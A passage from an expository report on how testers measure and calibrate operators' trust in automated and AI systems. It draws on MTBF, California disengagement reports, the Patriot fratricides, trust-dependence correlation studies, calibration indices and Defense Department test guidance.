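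A failure also counts only if somebody notices it. In a test, the testers know where the vehicles are and can find all 400 that the system misses. In service, most misses may go unnoticed, so an MTBF based on operators' reports could be much higher for the same system.

### Wear and circumstance

Measuring failures per hour makes sense for hardware because damage from heat, vibration and wear builds up with use. A constant failure rate is still a simplification, since new parts can fail from manufacturing defects and old ones from wear. The overall rate is often steady enough to treat as constant when a fleet's parts vary in age and technicians replace them as they fail. When it isn't, engineers can use a model in which the rate depends on age.

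Learned software, which gets its behaviour from training on examples and not from rules that a programmer wrote, does not wear out. It fails when it meets a situation it handles badly, and more hours matter only because they bring more situations. Suppose the drone's software fails on average once in 500 hours of clear weather and once in 20 hours of fog. Its MTBF then depends on the weather:

*5 per cent fog: 1 / (0.05/20 + 0.95/500) = 227 hours*

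*50 per cent fog: 1 / (0.50/20 + 0.50/500) = 38 hours*

Testers can avoid this problem by reporting a separate MTBF for each condition, but each condition then needs enough test hours of its own. At a site that has fog 5 per cent of the time, collecting 230 hours in fog would take 4,600 hours of flying.

Machines that run the same software can also fail together. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic signals, and Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The usual formula assumes that cars fail independently, but the power cut stopped several at once. However many hours the cars had driven among working signals, this weakness might not have appeared.

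Other failures need a rare combination of circumstances. The California State Assembly also describes an October 2021 crash of a test car from another company, Pony.AI. A diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location. The driving system shut down, and within 2.5 seconds the car had hit a street sign. Pony.AI corrected the code, so the crash is little help in estimating how often the corrected version would fail.

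Any software update can introduce new faults, which testers ignore if they count all the hours from the old version towards the new version's MTBF. If they discard those hours, they have to begin the 230 hours again, and a developer who issues an update every week will never finish.

### What reaches the operator

Operators of equally reliable systems can see very different numbers of failures. If ten operators each spend 20 hours using a system with an MTBF of 100 hours, each has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no failure. About eight of them will use a system that seems perfect, and about two will see at least one failure. Any difference in trust between these two groups would partly reflect luck.

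The timing of failures probably affects trust as well, but the MTBF is the same whether the four failures came in the first week or the last. An operator who sees a failure on the first day has no good experience to weigh against it. A recent failure is easier to remember than an old one, and it may be a better guide to current reliability if the software has just changed.

Failures on easy tasks may be especially damaging to trust. An operator who immediately spots a lorry in an open field, then finds that the system missed it, may conclude that the system can't handle anything harder. That conclusion would be reasonable about a person, but learned software can succeed on scenes that people find hard even when it fails on ones they find easy.

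Some people also react more strongly to any failure. Razin and Alexander describe a bias called the "perfect automation schema", in which people expect too much of automation and are very unwilling to forgive its errors. They add that making a machine more like a person or an animal might increase forgiveness but might also reduce initial trust.

Operators may never learn the MTBF, and telling them may not help much. Tate argues that data do not automatically produce appropriate trust, and that operators' reliance also depends on interface design, training and familiarity. He gives an example of evidence other than reliability data. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. Passengers could see that people close to the operation were willing to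 fly, although they learned nothing about failure rates.

Tate calls a system "assured" when the responsible authorities have enough justified confidence in it to permit its use. An MTBF, reported with its confidence interval and its definition of failure, is much better evidence for deciding whether to permit use than for judging what operators think of the system.

### Losing trust and regaining it

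Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, measured trust before and after people experienced failures in a driving simulator. The simulated car drove itself, but the driver had to take over when necessary. Each driver made four drives of about five minutes. Between the second and fourth minutes, the car began following the vehicle ahead too closely. On two drives it displayed a warning to brake when a collision was less than 5 seconds away, and on the other two it gave no warning. Traffic was light on half the drives and heavy on the rest.

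After each drive, the participants rated how well they understood the system, how far they agreed with its decisions and how trustworthy it was. These are the average scores out of 7 for the 50 drivers in the analysis:

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 4.96 | 3.89 |
| Heavy traffic | 4.35 | 3.89 |

The car failed on every drive, so the MTBF would have been about five minutes in all four conditions. Trust still differed by as much as one point, mainly because only some conditions included a warning. Drivers seem to judge a car less harshly when it detects its own failure, but MTBF doesn't distinguish such failures from those that occur without a warning.

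Attitudes also changed over the whole session, which lasted about 90 minutes. The share of drivers who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74 to 28 per cent. Agreement that automation is safer than manual driving fell from 58 to 24 per cent. Drivers' confidence in their ability to take back control fell much less, with strong agreement down from 38 to 28 per cent. If people choose between manual and automatic control by comparing trust with self-confidence, as Lee and Moray proposed, these drivers should have become keener to drive themselves. The share who would always rather keep manual control rose from 50 to 66 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant.

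The failures may not explain the whole fall in trust. The study had no comparison group whose car worked properly, so tiredness or an unconvincing simulator could have caused some of the change. The questions also concerned automated vehicles in general, and many drivers may have first imagined a better car than the one they encountered. Correa-Jullian and colleagues started with 72 volunteers and excluded invalid sessions, including some in which the automation failed in ways they had not planned.

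The experiment ended too soon to show whether the drivers would have regained their trust. The MTBF recovers slowly, because the drone system would have to run another 400 hours without failing before its MTBF doubled to 200 hours. An operator who learns that a technician has found and fixed the fault might regain trust within a day, while one who hears nothing may still be wary months later.

Two cases in California suggest that honesty about a failure can affect how well a company recovers from it. After Pony.AI's crash, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) withdrew its permit but restored it by late 2022, on condition that a safety driver was present. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by the company Cruise. The car stopped, then moved off and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims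 that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver.

Cruise's crash was also much more serious, so the cases don't isolate the effect of honesty. Still, Pony.AI's failure was one of ability, which better code could fix, whereas Cruise was accused of lacking integrity, and no number of hours without a failure would have answered that accusation.

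### When a takeover counts as a failure

The best-known public equivalent of an MTBF for self-driving cars has been miles per disengagement. Companies that tested cars on California's roads had to report each year how far the cars drove themselves and how often the system switched off or a test driver took over. Claims Journal (2020) called this a selective snapshot, but also the only standardised measure available to the American public.

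Journalists and campaigners used the figures to rank companies. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, put Waymo first with 29,945 miles per disengagement and Cruise second with 28,520. For the previous year, Claims Journal reported about 1,700 miles per disengagement for Zoox and 118 for Apple. Regulators say the reports are meant to provide transparency, not to rank companies, according to RV Travel's *Self-driving vehicles log 9 million miles in a year on California roads*.

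The campaign group Consumer Watchdog criticised Nuro because its average distance per disengagement fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Nuro reported 103 disengagements in the first year and 244 in the second, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The software may have become worse, the cars may have moved to harder streets, or the drivers may have become more cautious, but the ratio does not show which.

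A takeover is an override, so it depends on the driver as well as the car. Suppose a car would drive badly in 20 situations over 20,000 miles. A cautious driver takes over in all 20, and in another 20 that the car would have handled safely, which gives 500 miles per disengagement. A trusting driver takes over in only 8 of the 20 and nowhere else, which gives 2,500 miles. The car looks five times as reliable with the second driver, who let it drive badly 12 times. Overtrust can therefore produce a good figure, so citing that figure as a reason to trust the car is circular.

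Companies also have an incentive to keep disengagements down. Without falsifying anything, they can test on easy roads, tell drivers to wait longer before taking over, or decide afterwards that a takeover was not necessary for safety. A company whose drivers take over at the first doubt, which is probably the safest way to test, will look worse than its rivals. Teams also differ in what they report (Robohub, *What do California disengagement reports tell us*, 2019).

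Even official accounts of the old rule differ. The California State Assembly's paper defines a disengagement as a deactivation after the system detects a failure or when safety requires it. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the rule as requiring companies to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. A company that followed the first reading would report fewer disengagements than one that followed the second, even if their cars were identical.

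California adopted new regulations in April 2026 that abolish disengagement reports. The California DMV accepted manufacturers' argument that many disengagements happen for routine or discretionary reasons and reveal little about safety. Its *Order to Adopt* instead requires companies testing with a driver to file monthly reports of every time the driver took over in response to a system failure. The order defines such a failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis, and includes degraded performance. Companies must report these failures even if a simulation suggests that the car would have been fine.

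Companies testing without a driver must report when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. The regulations also require reports of miles driven and hard braking. The new reporting requirements start 120 days after the regulations take effect, which would be late August 2026 if the regulations took effect on the day they were adopted.

The new count leaves out precautionary takeovers, so it should depend less on how nervous the drivers are. It still depends partly on drivers, since a failure that the driver doesn't notice produces no takeover and so no report. The manufacturer also still has to judge whether a malfunction caused the takeover. The change makes the reports less useful for studying trust, because the precautionary takeovers that the DMV no longer wants were the ones most likely to reflect drivers' doubts.

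### The Patriot's reputation

A run of successes can raise trust further than the evidence justifies. The Patriot air-defence system entered the 2003 Iraq war with a strong reputation because it had reportedly succeeded against most of the ballistic missiles it engaged in the 1991 Gulf War. Razin and Alexander point out that its record was more mixed. In 1991, 28 American soldiers died in a barracks in Saudi Arabia when the system failed to engage a missile. There were also reports of repeated close calls with friendly aircraft, and an unpublished report predicted further trouble. The Army and the system's main contractor praised it despite these problems.

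Hitting missiles and sparing friendly aircraft are different tasks, and success at one is little evidence of success at the other. Before the 2003 war, the Army's tests involving aircraft consisted of a few live intercepts, tens of passes by real aircraft during tracking exercises, and hundreds of simulated flights. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features the tests had not included.

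Even perfect results in tests of that size would have left a lot of doubt about the error rate. If a system correctly identifies 300 aircraft out of 300, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the system would misidentify 200 aircraft in 20,000 flights past it. The calculation also holds only if the test flights resembled the real ones, and many did not.

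The Pentagon sent its batteries to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks that would require quick reactions, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the system was "largely automatic" in operation, as quoted by MIT Technology Review. There were in fact few missiles and many friendly aircraft, so a missile warning was more likely to be false than the planners had assumed.

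Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches in the war, so the two that hit allied aircraft were 18 per cent of the total. SpaceNews reports that the Defense Science Board nevertheless called the system's performance in missile defence a "substantial success". The two assessments are compatible because they concern different kinds of failure. But even nine successes against nine missiles would show only that the success rate was at least about 72 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and the task force was sure of only eight successes.

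After the shootings, the general in charge of air-defence artillery complained of crews' "unwarranted trust in automation" and asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate, according to *Not by Widgets Alone* in Armed Forces Journal. But in *Patriot Wars*, Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory, attributes the shootings to a complex mix of human and machine failures. He also argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot as one example of how flaws in procurement and software development contribute to military accidents.

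An MTBF based on equipment breakdowns could not have revealed the risk to friendly aircraft, because the radar, launcher and interceptor can all work without a fault while the system destroys one. To measure that risk, testers would have needed to count how often the system classified friendly aircraft as missiles, under conditions like those of the war, and how often its crews then let it fire.

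## Whether the measures agree with one another

Testers use trust ratings, override rates and checking rates as evidence of the same attitude. If all three reflect trust, an operator who reports high trust should override and check less than a colleague who reports low trust. Psychologists call this agreement between measures convergent validity, which is one part of construct validity.

Agreement is more convincing when the measures use different methods. Two questionnaires from the same session can agree because of the respondent's mood, which may explain some of the correlation between trust and usability scores. A questionnaire and a log of the operator's behaviour don't share this source of error, so if they agree, trust is a more likely reason.

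### Ratings and dependence across people

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed research that had measured both. On average, the correlation across people was "quite low", so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more.

The figures come from an earlier version of the review in Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. That version covers 14 articles in which researchers asked people about their trust and separately recorded how often they used the automation or agreed with it. The weighted average correlation between the two measures was 0.15 (0.13 in Patton's discussion), and individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71.

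At a correlation of 0.15, trust accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in dependence. Suppose a tester picks two operators at random and guesses that the one who reports more trust also depends more on the system. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the guess will be right about 55 per cent of the time.

The average is less reliable than one might expect from 14 articles. Patton's table lists 25 correlations between trust and dependence, but five come from one article by Chien and colleagues and seem to count the same 360 people three times. Weighting each correlation by its number of participants gives that article half of the total weight and produces an average of about 0.16. The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from an experiment by Muir and Moray with six people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97. Patton also notes that one article reported a significant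 correlation for reliance but omitted the figure for compliance, which was not significant. Omissions like this would make the average too high, so they are not a reason to think the link is stronger.

Patton analysed monitoring separately and found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and looking at the automation in studies that tracked people's eyes. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust, but the average comes from three correlations and only 41 people. Two of the three, −0.25 and −0.27, are from Hergeth and colleagues' study of drivers, whose result others have called strong. The average also leaves out Pak and colleagues' experiment, in which people had to make an effort to see more information and the correlation was positive (0.35). Including it would weaken the average correlation to −0.14. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating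 the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* describes findings on this relationship as scarce.

### When the system changes

Patton and Wickens also examined experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability increased both trust ratings and dependence, but the ratings rose twice as much. For example, if a software update raised the average trust rating from 50 to 70 on a 100-point scale, the share of outputs that operators accepted might rise only from 60 to 70 per cent. A tester who had only the ratings would probably overestimate the change in behaviour. The ratio depends on how researchers convert ratings and behaviour to a common scale.

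People often depend on automation less than its record justifies. Patton attributes this to people underestimating its reliability, and cites several experiments, including one on diagnostic aids by Wiegmann and colleagues (2001). People still respond to differences in reliability, and use a system that is right 80 per cent of the time more than one that is right 60 per cent.

Trust and dependence can therefore rise together when a system improves, even if the people who trust it most are not the ones who depend on it most. Suppose three drone operators use an old and a new version of the software:

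| Operator | Trust, old version | Outputs accepted, old version | Trust, new version | Outputs accepted, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 80% | 5 | 90% |
| G | 4 | 70% | 6 | 80% |
| H | 5 | 60% | 7 | 70% |

Each operator's trust rating rises by 2 points and their acceptance rate by 10 percentage points, so the measures agree perfectly within each person. Across the three operators, however, the order by trust is the reverse of the order by acceptance, with H reporting the most trust and accepting the fewest outputs. H may give higher ratings than F for the same attitude, or may be more skilled and so need the system less.

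In Lee and Moray's experiments with the pasteurisation plant, trust may have been more strongly related to use over time than across people. Lee's model, which included trust, self-confidence and other factors, explained most of the variation in how people used the controllers over time. But across the 18 participants in the 1992 experiment, Patton lists correlations between trust and use of −0.17, −0.18 and −0.23. A weak correlation across people therefore doesn't rule out that an operator's behaviour would change if their trust did.

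### Signallers and pilots

Most of this research took place in laboratories with people who were new to the system. One exception is a study of British rail signallers, who supervise software that sets routes for trains. They can let it run, switch it off, or set a route themselves before the software does. Researchers watched 21 signallers, all with at least five years' experience of the software, during 90-minute periods on ordinary working days. Every 5 seconds they recorded what the signaller was doing, and afterwards they asked each signaller to rate 19 statements about the software.

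Signallers on the same workstation faced almost the same trains at the same time of day, but the time they spent intervening ranged from 1 to 19 per cent. Compared with those who intervened most on the same workstation, those who intervened least agreed more strongly that they trusted the software and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups' ratings of its competence did not differ.

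This supports override rates as an indicator of trust, but only weakly. The researchers tested 19 statements against three kinds of activity in 13 people. Nine of those 57 tests were significant, and about three would be by chance alone. Signallers who monitored the software more did not report less trust, which is hard to reconcile with Patton's suggestion that monitoring is the best behavioural measure. The researchers also happened to observe one signaller twice on the same workstation. That signaller intervened far more on one day than on the other, although the trains were running smoothly both times, which a stable attitude cannot explain.

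Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, found no link between reported trust and behaviour. At a US Army laboratory, 17 military aviators each completed four five-minute trials on a computer simulation with four simultaneous tasks. They could hand any task to the automation at any time, and the program also prompted them to do so when their performance dropped too low. After each trial, they filled in Jian's trust checklist.

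Neither the checklist scores nor scores on a questionnaire about aviators' general propensity to trust automation predicted their logged behaviour (how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted and whether they followed a prompt). The propensity scores did predict the checklist scores.

The task and the workload were better predictors. Aviators handed over resource management without a prompt in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload higher. The task score also rose by about one point for each additional 10 per cent of the time that the automation was on.

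With 17 people, a correlation across people has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a link as weak as Patton's average. The aviators also used the automation about equally whether it was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Five minutes may have been too short for them to notice the difference, in which case it would have had little effect on their trust.

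### Advice from AI

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied how 800 online workers responded to AI advice. Each person saw one picture and a description of a social situation, along with an AI model's verdict on whether the conduct was morally acceptable and the model's reasoning. The researchers had planted errors in some of the reasoning. Participants said whether they saw an error, rated their agreement with the verdict, and rated whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

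| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement, 1 to 7 | Trust, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| A step missing | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Park and colleagues call agreement a "behavioral proxy" for trust, and the two correlated at 0.82. But participants rated their agreement on a scale from 1 to 7, just before rating their trust. They didn't act on the advice or lose anything if it was wrong. The high correlation is therefore weaker evidence of convergent validity than it appears, because it is closer to a correlation between two questionnaires than to one between a rating and an override log.

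Error reports are more like behaviour, since participants had to examine the reasoning to make them. Trust and error reports correlated at −0.45. Park and colleagues take this to mean that people who trust the model scrutinise its reasoning less. But people who find an error also have good reason to trust the model less, and the table fits that explanation too, because planted errors led to more reports and lower trust. Since participants rated their trust last, the correlation can't show whether low trust led them to find errors or resulted from finding them.

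Another result is better evidence that scrutiny can change while trust stays about the same. When the reasoning used confident phrases such as "without doubt", people reported fewer errors, but their trust and agreement hardly changed. A tester who collected only trust ratings would not have known that people were checking less carefully.

### Why the measures disagree

The simplest explanation for the low correlations is that trust and dependence are different things. If operators depend on a system only when their trust exceeds a threshold, those who rate their trust at 7 and 10 may behave identically, so ratings and logs can correlate weakly even when both are perfectly accurate.

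Measurement error weakens correlations as well. If the consistency of a measure is the share of its variation that is not random, then:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of ratings × consistency of behavioural measure)*

Suppose the true correlation between a trust questionnaire and a count of overrides in a short trial is 0.5, and their consistencies are 0.9 and 0.4 respectively. The observed correlation would be 0.30. Noise could therefore hide a moderate link, but it could not plausibly account for all of the difference between the two measures. To reduce a perfect correlation to 0.15, the behavioural measure would need a consistency of about 0.03, meaning almost all of its variation was random.

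The correlation between trust and behaviour also falls when either one varies little. If every operator in a test has had the same training on the same good system, their levels of trust may be much the same. A correlation of 0.5 among operators in general would fall to about 0.14 in a group whose trust varied only a quarter as much. The same happens when behaviour hardly varies, for example when almost everyone approves 97 per cent of requests.

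Workload and self-confidence can also change behaviour without changing trust. Patton tested both in three experiments in which people chose whether to use automation. In the first, a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence. Making the task harder did not change how much they used it, but it did not change their self-confidence either. In the second, people looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the automation differed only between the easiest and the hardest. In the third, which used the same task, perceived workload and changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence both influenced use. The Army aviators were also more willing to follow prompts when they were busy, which fits this explanation.

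People usually look at automation less when they trust it more, but a heavy workload can reverse this relationship. In a study by Karpinsky and colleagues that Patton describes, people with a heavier workload looked at the automation less and also trusted it less. A tester who interpreted less looking as more trust would have been wrong. Patton found only a few studies that had varied workload and measured both trust and dependence, and their results were inconsistent.

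These explanations can all be true. Noise and narrow ranges probably make the link look weaker than it is, but they would not explain why aviators followed more prompts when busy. Better measurement would probably not remove the threshold or the other causes of behaviour.

### Whether behaviour measures trust

A low correlation between ratings and behaviour doesn't show which of the two is the poor measure of trust. Ranes and colleagues describe their result as a gap between belief and behaviour, and conclude that self-reports alone cannot predict whether aviators will use automation. But they still call use of the automation "behavioral trust", and in an earlier review Ranes and other colleagues had rated behavioural measures as the best and most suitable for aeromedical work. If trust means using the automation, the questionnaires failed to measure it, whereas the log of automation use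 may be the poor measure if trust is an attitude.

The practical case for behaviour is strong because an operator's actions affect the mission directly, whereas ratings matter only if they influence what people do. Some designers therefore give behaviour more weight. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that estimates its user's trust from how often the user accepts its outputs, with a weight of 0.845, and how the user rates it, with a weight of 0.155.

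Patton takes the opposite position, that dependence is an outcome and that inferring trust from it often leads to wrong conclusions. An overloaded operator may have to depend on a system they distrust. Patton expects such an operator to feel more stress than a trusting colleague, monitor the system more and perhaps perform worse on other tasks. A tester who recorded only dependence would miss these effects.

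Experiments on reliability support the view that trust can be a cause of behaviour without being the same as behaviour. Patton cites three studies in which trust statistically accounted for part of the link between a system's reliability and people's dependence on it. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that trust has this role only when the operator has a clear choice and depending on the system involves risk. Patton also cites Hoff and Bashir, who similarly expect the link between trust and behaviour to be weaker when operators have less freedom to decide or can't judge how much the automation is helping them.

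Behaviour is reasonable evidence of trust when operators are free to choose, have something to lose and have a fairly constant workload. Otherwise, it is evidence of how they use the system, which may matter more to a buyer. A buyer who wants to know how operators would behave if conditions changed also needs evidence of what they think.

### Comparing responses with the system's correctness

To assess calibration, meaning whether operators trust a system by the right amount, testers need to know how well the system performed, even if ratings and behaviour agree perfectly. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) searched more than 1,000 papers and found 96 that tried to calibrate trust and compared it in some way with the system's capability, none of them a field study. They concluded that the way researchers measured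 calibration often limited what they could conclude from their results.

For a system whose outputs testers can mark right or wrong, the most direct method is to compare how often the operator accepts each kind:

*acceptance of correct outputs = correct outputs accepted / all correct outputs*

*acceptance of wrong outputs = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs*

Operators A and B, who both overrode 87 of the drone system's 1,000 outputs, have the same overall acceptance rate of 91.3 per cent. If letting an output stand counts as accepting it, their results are:

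| Operator | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 881 of 900 (97.9%) | 32 of 100 (32%) | 65.9 points |
| B | 822 of 900 (91.3%) | 91 of 100 (91%) | 0.3 points |

An operator who accepted every output, or accepted outputs at random, would have a difference of about zero, and B does no better. Signal detection theory gives the same ranking. If correct outputs are the signal and acceptance is the response, *d′* is about 2.5 for A and 0.02 for B.

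A high acceptance rate for wrong outputs suggests overtrust, and a low acceptance rate for correct outputs suggests undertrust. B accepts almost all outputs of both kinds, so it mainly resembles an operator who trusts too much, although 78 of its 169 final errors came from reversing correct outputs.

Testers should calculate the rates separately for alerts and silences. A accepts 87 per cent of correct alerts and 33 per cent of false ones, a difference of 53 points. A accepts 99 per cent of correct silences and 20 per cent of misses, a difference of 79 points. A therefore seems better at judging silences, but the 20 per cent is only 2 of 10 misses, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 56 per cent.

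### Indices of appropriate dependence

Acceptance rates include outputs that the operator would have agreed with anyway. If testers record the operator's own answer before showing the system's, they can calculate two indices from the cases in which only one of the two answers was right:

*appropriate acceptance = times the operator switched to the system's correct answer / times the operator was wrong and the system right*

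*appropriate rejection = times the operator kept their own correct answer / times the operator was right and the system wrong*

Suppose an operator judges 200 scenes in this way. In 40 of them the operator is wrong at first and the system is right, and the operator switches in 30 of those. In another 20 the operator is right at first and the system is wrong, and the operator keeps the original answer in 8 of those. Appropriate acceptance is 75 per cent and appropriate rejection is 40 per cent, so this operator defers to the system too readily. An operator who always deferred would score 100 and 0 per cent, and one who never deferred would score 0 and 100 per cent. Testers need to report both indices, because the average would be 50 per cent for either operator.

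Asking operators for their own answer first also changes the behaviour being measured. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, cite evidence that people over-rely on AI advice less often when they have to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Unless the real task also requires this, the indices may underestimate how often operators will over-rely on the system in service.

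### Repeated ratings and the area under a trust curve

Testers can also assess calibration from ratings alone if they collect them repeatedly. A graph of the ratings over time forms a trust curve, and the area under it summarises trust over the whole session:

*area = sum, over all intervals, of (rating at start + rating at end) / 2 × length of interval*

The area gives more weight to an attitude that lasts than to one that happens to be present when the questionnaire arrives. But it does not show when trust was high. Suppose three operators rate their trust from 0 to 100 every hour, while fog gradually reduces the system's accuracy:

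| | Start | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours | Area under curve | Area between curve and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's accuracy, % | 80 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 240 | – |
| Operator J | 80 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 240 | 0 |
| Operator K | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 240 | 60 |
| Operator L | 40 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 240 | 120 |

J, K and L all have the same area under the trust curve, although J's trust follows the system's accuracy, K's never changes and L's moves in the wrong direction. The area between the trust curve and the accuracy line distinguishes the three if testers count every gap as positive. Otherwise, L's undertrust in the first half would cancel the overtrust in the second.

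This comparison assumes that an operator who gives a trust rating of 80 expects the system to be right 80 per cent of the time, but many operators will not use the scale that way. Testers also have to choose which aspect of performance to compare with trust. The drone system judges 90 per cent of scenes correctly, but only 50 per cent of its alerts are correct. An operator who rates their trust at 70 trusts the system too little by the first standard and too much by the second.

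Ventura and colleagues used several such standards, including accuracy and the share of positive predictions that were correct. They asked 418 people in the UK to evaluate an AI system's predictions about 15 images of skin lesions and to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. They measured how far these ratings deviated from the system's performance. Calibration did not steadily improve over the 15 cases. The set of images people saw explained much more of the variation than what the researchers had told them about the system beforehand.

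Participants also found it hard to distinguish trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. High agreement between the three ratings therefore does not prove that any of them measures trust. A trust curve built from such ratings may mostly record how accurate people think the system is. The study recorded no decisions to use or reject the predictions, so it cannot show whether better-calibrated ratings would have led to better choices.

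When a user's ratings and behaviour disagree widely, a trust score that combines them depends on the weights the designer chooses. Ding and colleagues subtract an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust, and treat a large positive gap as overtrust and a large negative one as undertrust. Suppose a user accepts every output (a score of 1) but rates their trust at only 0.2, and the system's trustworthiness is 0.6. In a simplified version that takes a weighted average, Ding and colleagues' weights, which favour behaviour, would put the user's trust at 0.88, which is overtrust. Swapping the weights would put it at 0.32, which is undertrust. Testers should therefore report ratings and behaviour separately.

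### Good dependence without calibrated trust

Operator A could have produced this record, which looks like the result of well-calibrated trust, without considering the system's outputs at all. Suppose A judges every scene from the video alone, and is right about 98 per cent of the scenes that the system gets right and 68 per cent of those it gets wrong. The log would be identical, but it would reflect A's skill at recognising vehicles rather than A's opinion of the system.

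Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose an operator hands a task to the automation whenever they trust it more than they trust themselves. On a 10-point scale, the system deserves a 6 and the operator's own skill a 5, but the operator rates them at 9 and 8. The operator hands over the task, which is the right choice, although both ratings are 3 points too high. Later, after practice, the operator correctly rates their own skill at 5. Fog then lowers the trust the system deserves to 3, but the operator's trust falls only to 6. The operator still hands over the task, which is now the wrong choice.

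An operator can also have well-calibrated trust and still depend on the system poorly. They may know exactly how often the alerts are wrong but accept bad ones because they have no time to check them. Testers can measure trust more directly by looking at outputs the operator could not check, such as those that arrived while the video link was down. The operator cannot recognise individual errors in these outputs, but if their trust has good resolution, they should accept fewer of them in fog than in clear weather.

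## Using the measures in acceptance tests

An acceptance test ends in a decision about whether to take a system into service, so testers have to use override counts, ratings and response times to argue for or against acceptance. Official guidance gives them little help with these numbers.

### What the official guidance covers

The main American guidance is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). It covers military systems that act physically in the world, but not aids that only advise people. Software that flags vehicles in recorded video would fall outside it, although testers would face much the same problems in measuring trust.

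The guidebook also distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which it says testers can measure more objectively. A trustworthy system must above all perform effectively. It must also be safe, reliable and understandable, report problems it can't handle, and remain under human control when something goes wrong. Testers should establish when the system works, when it doesn't and when its performance is uncertain, because operators need this information to adjust their trust to the conditions. The guidebook leaves it to military leaders to manage differences between individual operators through education and training.

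The Department of Defense concedes that its models and measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are "not yet comprehensive or mature". It wants more than questionnaires, but it doubts that traditional measures such as reaction time and accuracy capture enough of what people do in complex settings. Instead, it recommends measuring how clearly people and machines divide their roles, how well each perceives and anticipates the situation, and whether they share information in time. The department sets no pass mark for trust in its section on team performance, where it warns that validating trust measures requires significant investment.

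The same section advises testers to match the test to the operator's role. If a person must approve each action, the test should show whether the display lets them make an informed decision. If they only monitor the system, the test should show whether it alerts them to anomalies and whether they respond effectively. If nobody supervises the system, testers have to check that it stays within the commander's intent. An override rate counts rejected proposals in the first case and interventions in the second, and doesn't apply in the third.

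### The Center for Calibrated Trust and its survey

In 2023, the Defense Department and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). No established standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI existed at the time, according to Carnegie Mellon's *SEI and DOD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. Research notes titled *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026) list an April 2025 CaTE guidebook on testing autonomous weapons.

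As part of CaTE, an Army laboratory in New Jersey studied soldiers' trust in armed drones and armed four-legged robots. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that existing questionnaires are too general for weapons in battle. They add that researchers validated them mainly on civilians, or on young service members with little operational experience. Their data come from 114 soldiers at six events, though the paper's online abstract gives the number as "over 80".

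| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop wargame | 13 | Fought two scenarios without robots, then with those projected for 2030 and 2040 |
| Demonstration | 10 | Watched four drone systems and heard explanations of their failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and a simulated armed robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Trained on new systems and used them with simulated munitions |
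| Engineering event | 23 | Used a robot and mission-planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live-fire event | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones (18) or trained with an armed robot (6) |

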